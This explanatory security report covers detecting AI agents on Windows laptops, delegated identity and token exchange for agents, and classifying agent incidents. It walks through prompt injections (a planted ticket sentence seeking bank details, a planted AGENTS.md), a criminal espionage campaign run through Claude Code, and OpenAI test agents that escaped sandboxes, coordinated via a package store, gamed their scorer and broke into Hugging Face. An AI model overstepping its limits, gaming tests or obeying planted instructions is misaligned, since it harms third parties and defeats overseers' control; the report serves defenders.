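Two agents on a test laptop left very different amounts of evidence. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. It had a recognisable install path, ran shells, and connected to the address range that Anthropic reserves for its API. It had also left an editor extension, a global package, configuration folders and a dated project history. A short Python script that imitated its behaviour left evidence in only two layers, a connection to Anthropic's range and a shell, and both disappear when the script stops. Windows may still record that python.exe ran, but almost any Python program could leave that record.

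### Combining a connection with a shell

Agent Detector, Canale and Soulis's open-source program, is designed to scan a Windows laptop every hour. It first looks for processes connected to a model service, using a 184-entry catalogue of model providers, resellers and similar services.

Windows lists each connection by IP address, so Agent Detector has to work out which service the address belongs to. This is easy for Anthropic, whose reserved address range carries only its own traffic. OpenAI and several others use a content-delivery network (CDN), which serves many unrelated sites from shared addresses. For those, Agent Detector checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names it has looked up and their addresses.

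Agent Detector next checks behaviour, and reports a probable agent if a process connected to a model has a shell or script interpreter among its children or grandchildren. Renaming the program doesn't defeat this check, because the check doesn't use the connected process's file name. A connection without a shell or interpreter gets medium confidence if the address belongs only to a model provider, and low confidence if the address is shared.

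Other rules fill some of the gaps. A local model produces no outside traffic, so Agent Detector checks the ports that such models usually use. It also reads the variables that redirect an agent to a relay, which is a server that passes requests on to a model provider. It reports any relay missing from the catalogue. Agent Detector uses a separate list of 39 tools to identify known products, including some that are installed but not running.

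The combined rule misses some agents. Some agents edit files or make web requests from within their own process and never start a shell, so detecting them requires other evidence.

### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested the program on 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads. The agents were Python, Node.js and PowerShell scripts. Most contacted a real model service every few seconds with an invalid key, then sent a harmless command to a shell. The components were AI software that doesn't qualify as an agent: a process that loaded a library for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a program that called a model but had no tools.

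Three of the harmless workloads were exactly the same scripts, pointed at two package indexes and a Microsoft service. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as `npm install` or building a program. The ninth was a loop of git commands that had inherited a setting containing a model service's address.

Each case ran for about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. Canale and Soulis repeated the full set five times with a standard user's rights and five times as an administrator, all on one laptop.

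They compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. The first matched the file names of known agents. The second, the interpreter rule, flagged any script interpreter, such as Python, that had a connection on the standard encrypted web port and a shell beneath it in the process tree. The third, the any-process rule, applied the same test to every program. The table shows the standard-user results, counting a case as detected if the detector flagged it in at least three of the five runs. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real agents that raise an alert.

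| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known file names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Canale and Soulis had built the twins to be indistinguishable from agents under such rules, so `npm install` is better evidence that false alarms occur in normal work. Among the programs already running on the laptop, the any-process rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also wrongly flagged VS Code and Windows Explorer. Both rules missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The interpreter rule also missed an agent running on a renamed copy of Node.js.

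The file-name detector could only score zero on the synthetic agents, because none of them was a real product. It did find the real products on the laptop.

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It caught two of the agents in only three runs out of five, and it found 11 of the 12 when run as an administrator. An earlier version had flagged the git loop, and a later one had missed all four agents whose providers sat behind a CDN. Canale and Soulis fixed both faults after seeing the results, so those five cases show that the fixes work but no longer test the tool on unseen cases. The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for Agent Detector's precision runs from 0.74 to 1.00, which overlaps the interpreter rule's 0.39 to 0.91.

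The definition of success was also generous, because it included the browser-driving agent and one that connected only intermittently, even though Agent Detector found only a connection to a model for each, and no shell. It reported the same result for the component that had no tools. If only the combined rule counts, it found 10 of the 12 agents, the same number as the any-process rule but without the four false alarms. On this evidence, adding identity helped more by removing false alarms than by finding extra agents.

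The test also could not show whether timing distinguishes agents from their non-agent counterparts. Because the keys were invalid, no model streamed a reply, so the synthetic agents lacked the timing patterns that a richer behavioural detector would use.

### Agents that a periodic scan misses

Canale and Soulis added three cases they expected to be difficult, and Agent Detector missed all of them. One agent reached its model through a relay whose address was written into the script but missing from the catalogue. Another ran for five seconds and ended before the scan. The third ran inside WSL 2, the Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine, where the host's process and connection tables don't show it. The behavioural rules caught the agent with the hidden relay, but they would have flagged its harmless twin too.

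Agent Detector can identify the four providers behind a CDN only while the DNS cache holds their entries. An agent that keeps one connection open never looks the name up again, so its provider can become unidentifiable while the agent is still connected. In a six-minute experiment with such agents, 168 of 288 scans identified the provider, and none did so after 295 seconds. OpenAI's entries lasted a minute at most. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that holds a single connection to one of these providers for hours.

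Real agents also pause, which Canale and Soulis imitated with an agent that called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans run at random intervals (38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 54%).

A company that scans every hour gets several chances to detect an intermittent agent. Suppose each scan has a one-in-three chance of detecting it, and the laptop is scanned eight times in a working day. If the scans are independent, the chance that all eight miss the agent is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 96%.

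That figure assumes the agent is working whenever a scan runs. If it works during only two of the eight scans, the chance falls to 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. Regular schedules can lower the chance further. Scans that start on the hour will all miss an agent that runs from ten past to twenty past each hour, however many scans there are.

Something similar happened in the main test, where both the scans and the intermittent agent ran on fixed schedules. Agent Detector found the agent when its third scan began less than about 26 seconds into the case, and missed it when that scan began up to a second later. This is why it caught the agent in three of the five standard-user runs and in none of the administrator runs. Random scan times would prevent this alignment, but they wouldn't help catch an agent that runs once a week.

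The chance of detecting an agent also depends on its provider. Agent Detector could report this agent from its connection alone because the agent used Anthropic's reserved addresses. If the provider had been behind a CDN, Agent Detector would also have had to catch one of the agent's brief shells at the same instant, which happened in only four of the 40 scans. At that rate, eight independent scans would find the agent about 57% of the time, as long as the provider's name was still in the cache.

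### Other places to look

Continuous telemetry avoids the timing problem. EDR products and Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, can record each process start, connection and name lookup as it happens. A company could write a rule that fires when a process looks up a model provider's name and then starts a shell. Canale and Soulis expect this to catch short-lived agents, but they did not test it. The company would have to collect and store far more data, and the rule would not show which agents are installed or how employees have configured them. The rule would also need a list of model services, so it could miss an agent that uses an unlisted relay.

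Many companies already send web traffic through a proxy that compares it with a catalogue of cloud applications. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000. A proxy can detect a connection to a model provider but can't show which process opened it, so an approved coding agent and a home-made script may look the same. It can't detect the use of local models, or traffic from a laptop outside the corporate network unless the laptop has proxy software installed. A newer encryption standard, Encrypted Client Hello, also hides the server's name in transit. However, a proxy may catch traffic from a virtual machine that an endpoint scan could miss.

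Researchers have also tried to identify agents from encrypted traffic by the sizes and timing of its packets, a kind of evidence that the twin argument does not rule out. AgentPrint, a system that Canale and Soulis cite, identified which agent had produced a traffic sample with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). That is encouraging for behavioural detection, but telling agents apart is a different task from distinguishing an agent from a build script.

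The method requires equipment on the network path and trained models, and it produces a probability without identifying the process or the user. It can also reveal more than a company needs to know to find an unapproved tool. In related work, researchers inferred the topics of 53% of an AI assistant's encrypted replies.

A software inventory lists what is installed on each machine. It is good at finding ordinary products, but it misses scripts that have no installer, and it doesn't show whether anyone uses the products it lists.

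None of the endpoint methods can find an agent that runs entirely on someone else's servers. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits code and runs tests in GitHub's own environment. To find such an agent, defenders need records from the platform that hosts it. Microsoft's Defender portal lists cloud agents separately from local ones. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender can find agents on four platforms: Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Foundry, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

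### Agent inventories in Defender and Bitdefender

Security vendors have built agent discovery into their endpoint products, which mostly relies on lists of known agents. Microsoft's *Now generally available* announced on 29 October 2026 that Defender's discovery of local agents was ready for general use on Windows and macOS. Defender finds supported agents by observing their activity, and records each agent's version, device, user account and configured MCP servers. The preview documentation also lists auto-approve status, which could help a SOC find agents that act without asking for approval.

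The preview required Microsoft's antivirus software to be in active mode, which would exclude machines that use another vendor's product as their primary antivirus. Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) reports that a company needs at least the Plan 2 licence for Defender for Endpoint, and that Microsoft has not said whether discovery works with the version included in Business Premium, its package for smaller companies.

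Bitdefender's inventory is based on configuration data. According to The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), it collects information about AI software during a risk scan of Windows machines. It covers editor extensions, local models, MCP servers and AI services that employees use through a browser. Bitdefender recognises more than 50 agents and more than 70,000 add-on skills. It does not inspect prompts or chat history, so it can show that a coding agent is connected to a database but not what the agent did there. Tanium's AgentSight offers a similar inventory and also covers Linux, according to Sugue's *Tanium launches AgentSight to govern AI tools on endpoints* (2026).

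A list of known products can't include a script that an employee wrote last week, and Canale and Soulis found no mechanism in the vendors' documentation for identifying agents that aren't products. The list also needs constant updating. Microsoft said it covered more than 20 local agents earlier in 2026, more than 50 in October and more than 60 in November. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because October's includes MCP servers and November's also covers a network product, but they suggest that such a list goes out of date quickly.

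Agent Detector's catalogue had the same problem. It treated one settings folder as a trace of GitHub's command-line agent. When GitHub's VS Code software began using that folder too, Agent Detector reported leftovers of the command-line agent even though it wasn't installed.

### Counting unapproved agents

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a large company that had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 when it turned on CrowdStrike's discovery feature. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were unapproved tools.

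The number of agents depends on what counts as one. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop is a single entry. By that method, 6,000 developers with three tools each would have 18,000 agents. If the company's 300 approvals were for tools or projects rather than individual installations, the gap would be weak evidence of how many employees broke the rules. Columbus's account doesn't make clear what either number counted.

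An agent can be running without anyone using it. When run with administrator rights, Agent Detector reported background services belonging to Claude Cowork and Codex that run whether or not anyone opens the applications. Canale and Soulis recommend counting these services separately.

Still, there is reason to think companies are missing a good deal. *Bitdefender Launches AI Risk Tool* (gHale, 2026) reports a survey of 1,200 security practitioners in which 47% of organisations lacked full visibility of employees' AI use. Canale and Soulis cite Snyk, another security vendor, which found at least one MCP server in about half of nearly 10,000 developer environments and estimated that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI software. Both vendors sell discovery tools, and Snyk's estimate comes from its own discovery customers.

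How a company responds to finding an agent can affect what it finds later. Agent Detector shows the employee a notice that names the tool and links to the company's AI policy. It repeats the notice at every scan while the agent remains, but does not block anything. Canale and Soulis reason that most people who run unapproved agents mean well, and that blocking too early pushes them towards personal devices, where the company sees even less. Microsoft's deployment guidance, by contrast, describes scans that employees never notice.

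Silent scanning avoids interruptions, but hourly results for a named user form a record of when that person uses an agent. French law requires employers to tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and those with 50 or more employees must also consult the works council.

Discovery also has to be repeated, because agents create software of their own. They write scripts, install MCP servers and set up automations, and some of those call a model and act in turn. Canale and Soulis describe the number of unapproved items, X, from one month to the next as

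X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρA(t).

Here A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of items each of them creates through those agents in a month. Each month, the company finds and removes, or owners abandon, a share δ of the existing items. A share φ of the items are agents, each of which creates σ new items a month. The total number of items grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ, even when no more employees adopt agents.

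In Canale and Soulis's illustration, each agent user creates half an item a month and σφ is 0.10, where σ is the rate at which such agents create further software without a person involved. If the company removes 5% of items a month, the total eventually grows by about 5% a month without limit. If it removes 15%, the total settles at ten items per employee once everyone uses agents. Canale and Soulis chose these values to show how the model behaves, and they know of no measurement of σ.

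## Whose authority an agent acts under

A company that has found an agent still needs to know whose permissions the agent uses. An agent that summarises a support ticket might act as the employee who asked for the summary, as itself, or as itself on the employee's behalf. This affects what the ticket system lets the agent do and whose name it logs.

A system makes two checks before granting access. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, for example through a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Many cloud services use a token for both checks. A token is a piece of signed data that an identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID, issues after authentication. An employee's browser, or an agent, attaches the token to each request. The token contains an account identifier and usually a list of permissions, called scopes.

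The account behind a token can be one of three kinds:

- A human account belongs to a person, who signs in with a password, a passkey or MFA. It usually comes with a mailbox and a place in the organisation chart.
- A service account belongs to a program. Entra's version is the service principal, which Microsoft designed for long-lived services with a known owner.
- An agent identity is a newer kind of account, for AI agents. Some agents exist only for minutes, and an automated workflow may create and destroy thousands of them a day, so administrators need to create and retire these accounts in bulk.

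Many coding agents have no account of their own and use the sessions and keys they find on the employee's laptop.

### What sign-in checks and baselines miss

Most identity protection checks happen when someone signs in. After that, Microsoft says, Entra re-evaluates a company's access policies each time an application requests a token, typically when the old one expires or a critical event forces an earlier check. A sample agent token in Microsoft's documentation lasts just over eight hours. Real lifetimes vary, but an agent that runs forty commands per request could handle many requests in that time.

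An agent that inherits a live session starts after the employee has passed the checks and, like the intruder on Quick Assist, works from her own laptop. Microsoft says Entra's check for copied tokens also compares the application and browser details with what is normal for the user, but an agent that controls her browser may match those too.

Giving the agent its own identity prevents confusion with the employee, but some of the evidence is lost. Microsoft notes that agent identities can obtain tokens without the device, location and MFA signals that its policies use to assess human users. Its risk engine therefore relies on a baseline of each agent's normal activity. One detection flags an agent that requests resources it doesn't usually access, and another flags a sudden rise in sign-ins. Microsoft describes both as offline detections, so their results arrive after the sign-in.

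A baseline suits a backup job because the job reads the same servers every night. AdminDroid, a vendor of Microsoft 365 administration tools, expects baselines to suit agents too, and describes their routines as generally consistent and predictable. But in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can limit an agent to the permissions it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

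The right view probably depends on how narrow the agent's job is. An agent that only summarises tickets for one team will have a stable pattern of access. A general office agent may look into a failed invoice export on Monday and a supplier contract on Tuesday, so unfamiliar resources are normal for it. But a hijacked ticket agent could steal data from within the ticket system without opening anything unfamiliar.

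### One ticket and four possible log entries

Suppose the accounts employee asks an agent to summarise ticket 4127. In the simplest arrangement, the agent reuses her session token. The token's subject field, `sub`, identifies her, so the log will show that she read the ticket. She had permission to read it, but an investigator has no way to tell that the agent opened it and she didn't.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this kind of access impersonation. A service that receives the token can't distinguish the agent from the employee. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the service can see that it represents the employee. RFC 8693 is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. The standard extends OAuth, the usual method for giving an application limited access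 to an account without handing over the password.

With token exchange, the agent gets its access in three steps:

1. The agent sends two tokens to the authorisation server, the part of the identity provider that issues tokens. The subject token represents the employee, and the actor token represents the agent. The agent also specifies the service it wants to use and the scopes it wants.
2. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. Her token may include a `may_act` field that identifies who is allowed to.
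3. The server issues a new token for the ticket system.

The main contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "ticket-system",
  "sub": "accounts-employee",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "act": { "sub": "summary-agent" }
}
```

The employee is still the subject, and the `act` field identifies the agent as the actor. If the agent leaves out the actor token, the exchange can only produce an impersonation token.

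Now suppose the customer wrote in Portuguese, and the summary agent passes the job to a translation agent. The translation agent exchanges the token again, and the server nests one actor inside the other:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "translation-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "summary-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. The second agent appears in the log only if it makes its own token exchange instead of reusing the first agent's token.

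| How the request reaches the ticket system | Subject | Actor | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reuses the employee's token | Employee | None | The employee read the ticket |
| The agent exchanges tokens | Employee | Summary agent | The summary agent read it for the employee |
| A second agent exchanges tokens again | Employee | Translation agent, with the summary agent nested inside | The translation agent read it for the employee, after a handover from the summary agent |
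| A second agent reuses the first agent's token | Employee | Summary agent | The summary agent read it for the employee |

The chain is more useful for investigation than for access control. Under the standard, the ticket system must base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. It therefore can't refuse the translation agent just because an unapproved agent passed on the job. The authorisation server would have to refuse the exchange instead.

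Jones and colleagues recommend narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse of delegated rights, and one of their example tokens expires after a minute. Requesting access to several services at once makes it harder to keep scopes narrow, because a token request covers every requested scope at every requested service. For example, if an agent needs to read a ticket and write a document, a single request for read and write access to both the ticket system and the shared drive covers four permissions, two more than it needs. Two separate requests would avoid the extra permissions.

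These measures do not cover files on the laptop. When an agent opens a local file, such as the SSH keys in Li and colleagues' example, no identity provider is involved, so better tokens would not have changed that record.

### The confused-deputy problem

Suppose an attacker plants a sentence in ticket 4127 telling the agent to find another customer's bank details and add them to its reply. The agent has a valid token for reading tickets, the employee has permission to read both customers' tickets, and the log correctly identifies both the agent and the employee. The attacker gets the bank details even though every check succeeds.

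Security researchers use the term "confused-deputy problem" for cases where a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Prompt injection can trick an agent into misusing the permissions it already has, though it doesn't grant new ones, as AdminDroid points out. A valid token proves that the agent had permission to act, but not that the action served the employee's request, because the token doesn't contain the request.

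*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls the request the agent's mission. It is an IETF draft whose six authors include employees of Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. They expect a planning step to turn the mission into a list of permissions, but leave the method out of scope. They also want monitoring systems to look for confused-deputy behaviour by correlating events across agents, tools and services. The audit fields they require cover the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time, a correlation identifier, the assessed risk and any later revocation, but not the mission. An investigator could use the correlation identifier to find the original request only if another system had kept it.

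Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) see the same gap in existing audit logs, which often capture isolated events without consistently representing delegation or what the user intended. Their draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, proposes linking those records.

Narrower permissions can stop some of these attacks. If the token covered only ticket 4127, the agent couldn't open the other customer's ticket. A company could also fix the permissions before the agent reads anything, so that text in the ticket couldn't influence them. Kasselman and colleagues suggest transaction tokens for a related purpose. Each token passes between the components of a service and applies to one specific transaction, so a thief can't reuse it with a larger payment amount.

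The right permissions can be hard to know in advance. They are easy to know for a summary of one ticket, but in the invoice example it only becomes clear which logs and settings the agent needs after it has started looking. The company can either grant broad access at the beginning or have someone approve additions along the way.

Approval also has problems. Kasselman and colleagues describe a scheme in which the authorisation server has to confirm the employee's decision, perhaps by sending a prompt to the employee's phone, rather than relying on a "yes" clicked in the agent's own window. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such prompts fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task. Frequent prompts would also interrupt the employee, and developers already use permission-bypass flags to avoid interruptions.

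The same draft bars the language model from accessing credentials. The agent program holds the tokens and attaches them to requests, so planted text can't make the model reveal one. This protects against token theft but not against a confused deputy attack, in which the attacker gets the agent to use the token on their behalf.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is one of the more developed systems for agent identities. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. A company creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials, and the individual identities have none. This makes agents easy to create and delete, but an attacker who obtained a blueprint's credential could request tokens for every agent made from that blueprint.

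When an agent acts for an employee, she first signs in to an application, which sends her token to the blueprint. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, the blueprint then presents its own credential to Entra as part of an exchange that gives the agent a new token for the service it needs. Microsoft advises against using a stored secret as this credential in production and recommends a managed identity where possible.

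Entra doesn't record the agent in the standard `act` field. It uses an older field for the application that requested the token, plus numeric codes for the kinds of account involved. Microsoft describes three cases:

| How the agent acts | Subject's object ID | Subject type | Requesting application | Agent codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For an employee | The employee | User | Agent identity | 11 for the actor |
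| On its own | Agent identity | Application | Agent identity | 11 for the actor and the subject |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | User | Agent identity | 11 for the actor, 13 for the subject |

The agent's own user account is for systems that accept only users. A service that logs only the subject and its type will record a user both when the agent uses that account and when it acts for an employee. To identify the agent, the service must also log the requesting application and preferably the codes. An organisation could therefore buy Agent ID, configure it correctly and still find only the employee's name in an application's log.

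According to Microsoft, when an agent works on an employee's behalf, Entra applies the access policies for users and groups, not those for agent identities. A rule that blocks certain agent identities from the finance system therefore won't by itself stop those agents when they act for someone in finance. Administrators can still restrict delegated access, because Entra also applies its policies to the token exchange, but they have to write a separate rule.

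Microsoft's release summary still marks the new setup wizard as a preview, and Microsoft also labels its agent risk detections as previews. Entradiff, a site that tracks changes in Microsoft's documentation, lists a preview policy for abandoned agents. The policy notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. In March 2026, before general availability, a post on Microsoft's community site called the access controls for agents "very limited" compared with those for users and workloads. The release summary now lists policy templates for agents that act alone, agents that act for users, and agents with a high risk score.

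Agent ID also supports agents on other platforms, including Amazon Bedrock, but someone has to set up the identity and connect the agent to it. It therefore doesn't cover home-made agents that use an employee's own token. Microsoft requires an Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 licence for each user, though not for each agent, and some of the security features need further licences.

Auth0, another identity provider, does use the `act` field. It can also label the subject or actor as an AI agent, but only for services whose owners switch this on, because some existing software may assume the subject is always a person. Auth0 limits a delegation chain to five hops.

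### Whether an agent is just another service account

Companies have given programs their own accounts for years, and the technical documents partly support the view that agents need nothing new. Microsoft defines an agent identity as "a special service principal". Kasselman and colleagues treat agents as workloads, a general term for running software that needs an identity, and they propose no new protocols. Delegation isn't new either. The IETF published the token exchange standard in January 2020, and its main example is a web service that calls other services for a user.

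Microsoft replies that it designed service principals for "static, deterministic workloads", and that they lack an enforced human sponsor, log entries that identify agents, and a blueprint to manage them. These features are useful but administrative, and a disciplined company could reproduce some of them for ordinary service accounts.

An administrator can list the permissions a backup job needs and grant only those, but an agent has to handle requests that nobody has made yet. The administrator must therefore guess which permissions the agent will need, and a cautious guess will leave it unable to do some of its work.

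Sharing an agent makes this problem worse. If forty employees use one ticket agent whose service account can read every ticket, the ticket system's log shows only the agent, not who made each request. An employee could also receive a summary of tickets she isn't allowed to open. With delegated access, the agent uses the rights of whoever made the request, and the log can identify both the agent and that person. Booth and colleagues raise a harder case, in which the agent combines data from several sources and the result may be more sensitive than any one of them.

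So the objection is largely right about authentication, because existing methods of proving a program's identity should work for agents too. It is much weaker for authorisation and detection, which both depend on knowing what the program is supposed to do.

### Standards still in draft

The 2020 token exchange standard allows incompatible products, as the difference between Entra's and Auth0's tokens shows. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications provide the components for representing delegated actors but no consistent way to do so across token types. That document was an individual's draft with no formal standing in April 2026, but Auth0 has already based its agent labels on it.

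The work by Kasselman and colleagues has gone further, though it is still not a standard. The IETF's workload identity group adopted it and, by September 2026, had replaced the original with its own draft. In May, the IETF (2026) also circulated a proposed new charter for its OAuth group that would add authorisation for automated agents working for users, including across several organisations.

Other individual drafts address narrower problems. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Anthropic, 2026) covers platforms that host many agents for each customer. A service would establish trust with the platform once, and the customer could then create agents without registering each one with that service. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, Alibaba, 2026) would combine delegation across several agents with evidence that the user consented.

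NIST is at an earlier stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a laboratory demonstration with commercial products, which would lead to a practice guide. It consists mostly of questions, including how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how a company can tie those actions to a human's authorisation. NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The project was still in planning in November 2026, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the concept paper.

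### Consent grants to outside AI services

An employee can also delegate authority to an agent without installing anything. She visits an outside AI service in her browser, connects her work mailbox, and approves a list of permissions. OAuth exists for this kind of arrangement. In the IETF's example, users of a photo-sharing site let a printing site print their private pictures without giving it their passwords.

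When she clicks the button, the AI service sends her browser to the mailbox provider's authorisation server, where she signs in and approves the request. The server sends a one-time code back to the AI service through her browser. The AI service then proves its identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token. From then on, the AI service's computers can contact the mailbox provider directly, even when her laptop is off.

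Endpoint products record very little of this. EDR might log a browser connecting to two websites, which is routine. The later traffic runs between two cloud providers, so it doesn't pass through the company's proxy. MFA doesn't prevent the grant, because the right person is signing in. Kasselman and colleagues recommend passkeys because they resist phishing, but a passkey protects only the sign-in and doesn't stop her from approving a request she should refuse.

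The access may also last much longer than the task. An authorisation server can issue a refresh token, which lets an application get new access tokens after the user has left. An employee who wanted a summary of one email thread may have given the service access to her whole mailbox until the grant expires or someone withdraws it. Anyone who can email her can then send the agent instructions, and if the agent follows them, the company has no process tree to examine.

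The evidence is at the identity provider and in the mailbox provider's logs. A blue team can review which outside applications hold grants, who approved each grant and which scopes it includes, starting with applications that can read entire mailboxes or document stores. It can also require an administrator's approval for the broadest scopes. NIST's planned project may not help much with this at first, because Booth and colleagues plan to start with agents inside the enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

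## Attacker-run, hijacked and overreaching agents

In the attack through ticket 4127, the log showed whose access the agent used, but not who wanted the other customer's bank details. A blue team needs to know both before it can decide what to fix, and most incidents involving agents fit one of three combinations:

| Case | Who set the goal | Whose access the agent uses | Evidence that would identify it |
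|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker-run agent | An intruder | Access that the intruder stole or gained by breaking in | The intruder's prompts, which the model's provider may hold |
| Hijacked agent | An intruder, through something the agent read | The organisation's own | The planted instruction, and a change of course after the agent read it |
| Overreaching agent | The organisation or its employee | The organisation's own, plus anything the agent finds on the way | The original task, and no intruder's instruction in anything the agent read |

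Attacker-run, hijacked and overreaching agents can all run identical commands, so an analyst can rarely tell them apart from EDR records alone. Each needs a different response. A blue team locks out an attacker-run agent as it would any other intruder. After a hijacking, the team has to find the planted text and any other agents that read it. When an agent overreaches, there is no intruder to lock out, and the company has to change the task, the permissions or the model. Overreach is the hardest of the three to confirm, because an analyst must first rule out a planted instruction in everything the agent read.

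### An espionage campaign run through Claude

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known attacker-run case. Anthropic's threat intelligence team detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

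Anthropic noticed the campaign because the intruders were its customers, so it could see their prompts and that requests were arriving faster than people could have made them. Over about the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it found them and notified victims. On a victim's own network, the same activity would have looked like any other intrusion with stolen credentials.

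The operators falsely told Claude in their prompts that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. A genuine tester would write much the same thing, so a provider can't tell from prompts alone whether the work is authorised. It also needs to know who the customer is and whether the target agreed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But providers can watch only their own models, and no provider would notice an intruder who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines.

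### A planted file in a Downloads folder

The AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found is an example of hijacking. Whoever wrote the file set the goal, and the coding agent would have pursued it with the developer's permissions. Forever says it stepped in before any code ran. It could not trace the file's origin, so nobody knows how long the file had been there or whether anyone targeted this customer deliberately.

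The case was easy to classify because the instruction was still available. An attacker could also put an instruction in a web page or a ticket comment and then delete it. An analyst would then have only a process tree showing that a developer's agent installed a malicious package, and couldn't tell from it whether the agent had been hijacked or had picked the package by mistake.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

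The overreaching case is much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. The models ran as agents, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted for them.

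According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents, without being told to, got out through Artifactory, found credentials that other people had exposed on the internet, and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents' goal came from the test itself. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the agents' transcripts. They reach a slightly different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

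Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in which a malicious dataset ran code on one of its servers, followed by the theft of credentials and movement through several internal clusters over a weekend. The agents entered the production systems on 11 July and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. By then they had gone from a single server to administrative access across several clusters, which OpenAI says took under 13 hours. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion when its AI-assisted alert triage connected several signals.

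Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model it used or who was running it, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It was reasonable to treat the intrusion as the work of an attacker, because an attacker-run agent would also use stolen credentials and relay its commands through public services, and Hugging Face couldn't have learned from its own logs that the goal was a better test score. The classification therefore depends on which defender is making it, since OpenAI was dealing with its own agents exceeding their task and Hugging Face with an attack from outside.

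### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had more to go on. Its agents had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. Stronger signals followed:

| Date in 2026 | What came to OpenAI's attention | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open services | Traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
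| 5 July | An alert after the agents' traffic had knocked Artifactory offline | Found that agents had administrator control of it, took it down, revoked their credentials, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure of the day before | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related activity | Stopped the ExploitGym runs after an initial investigation |
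| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside | Contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials |

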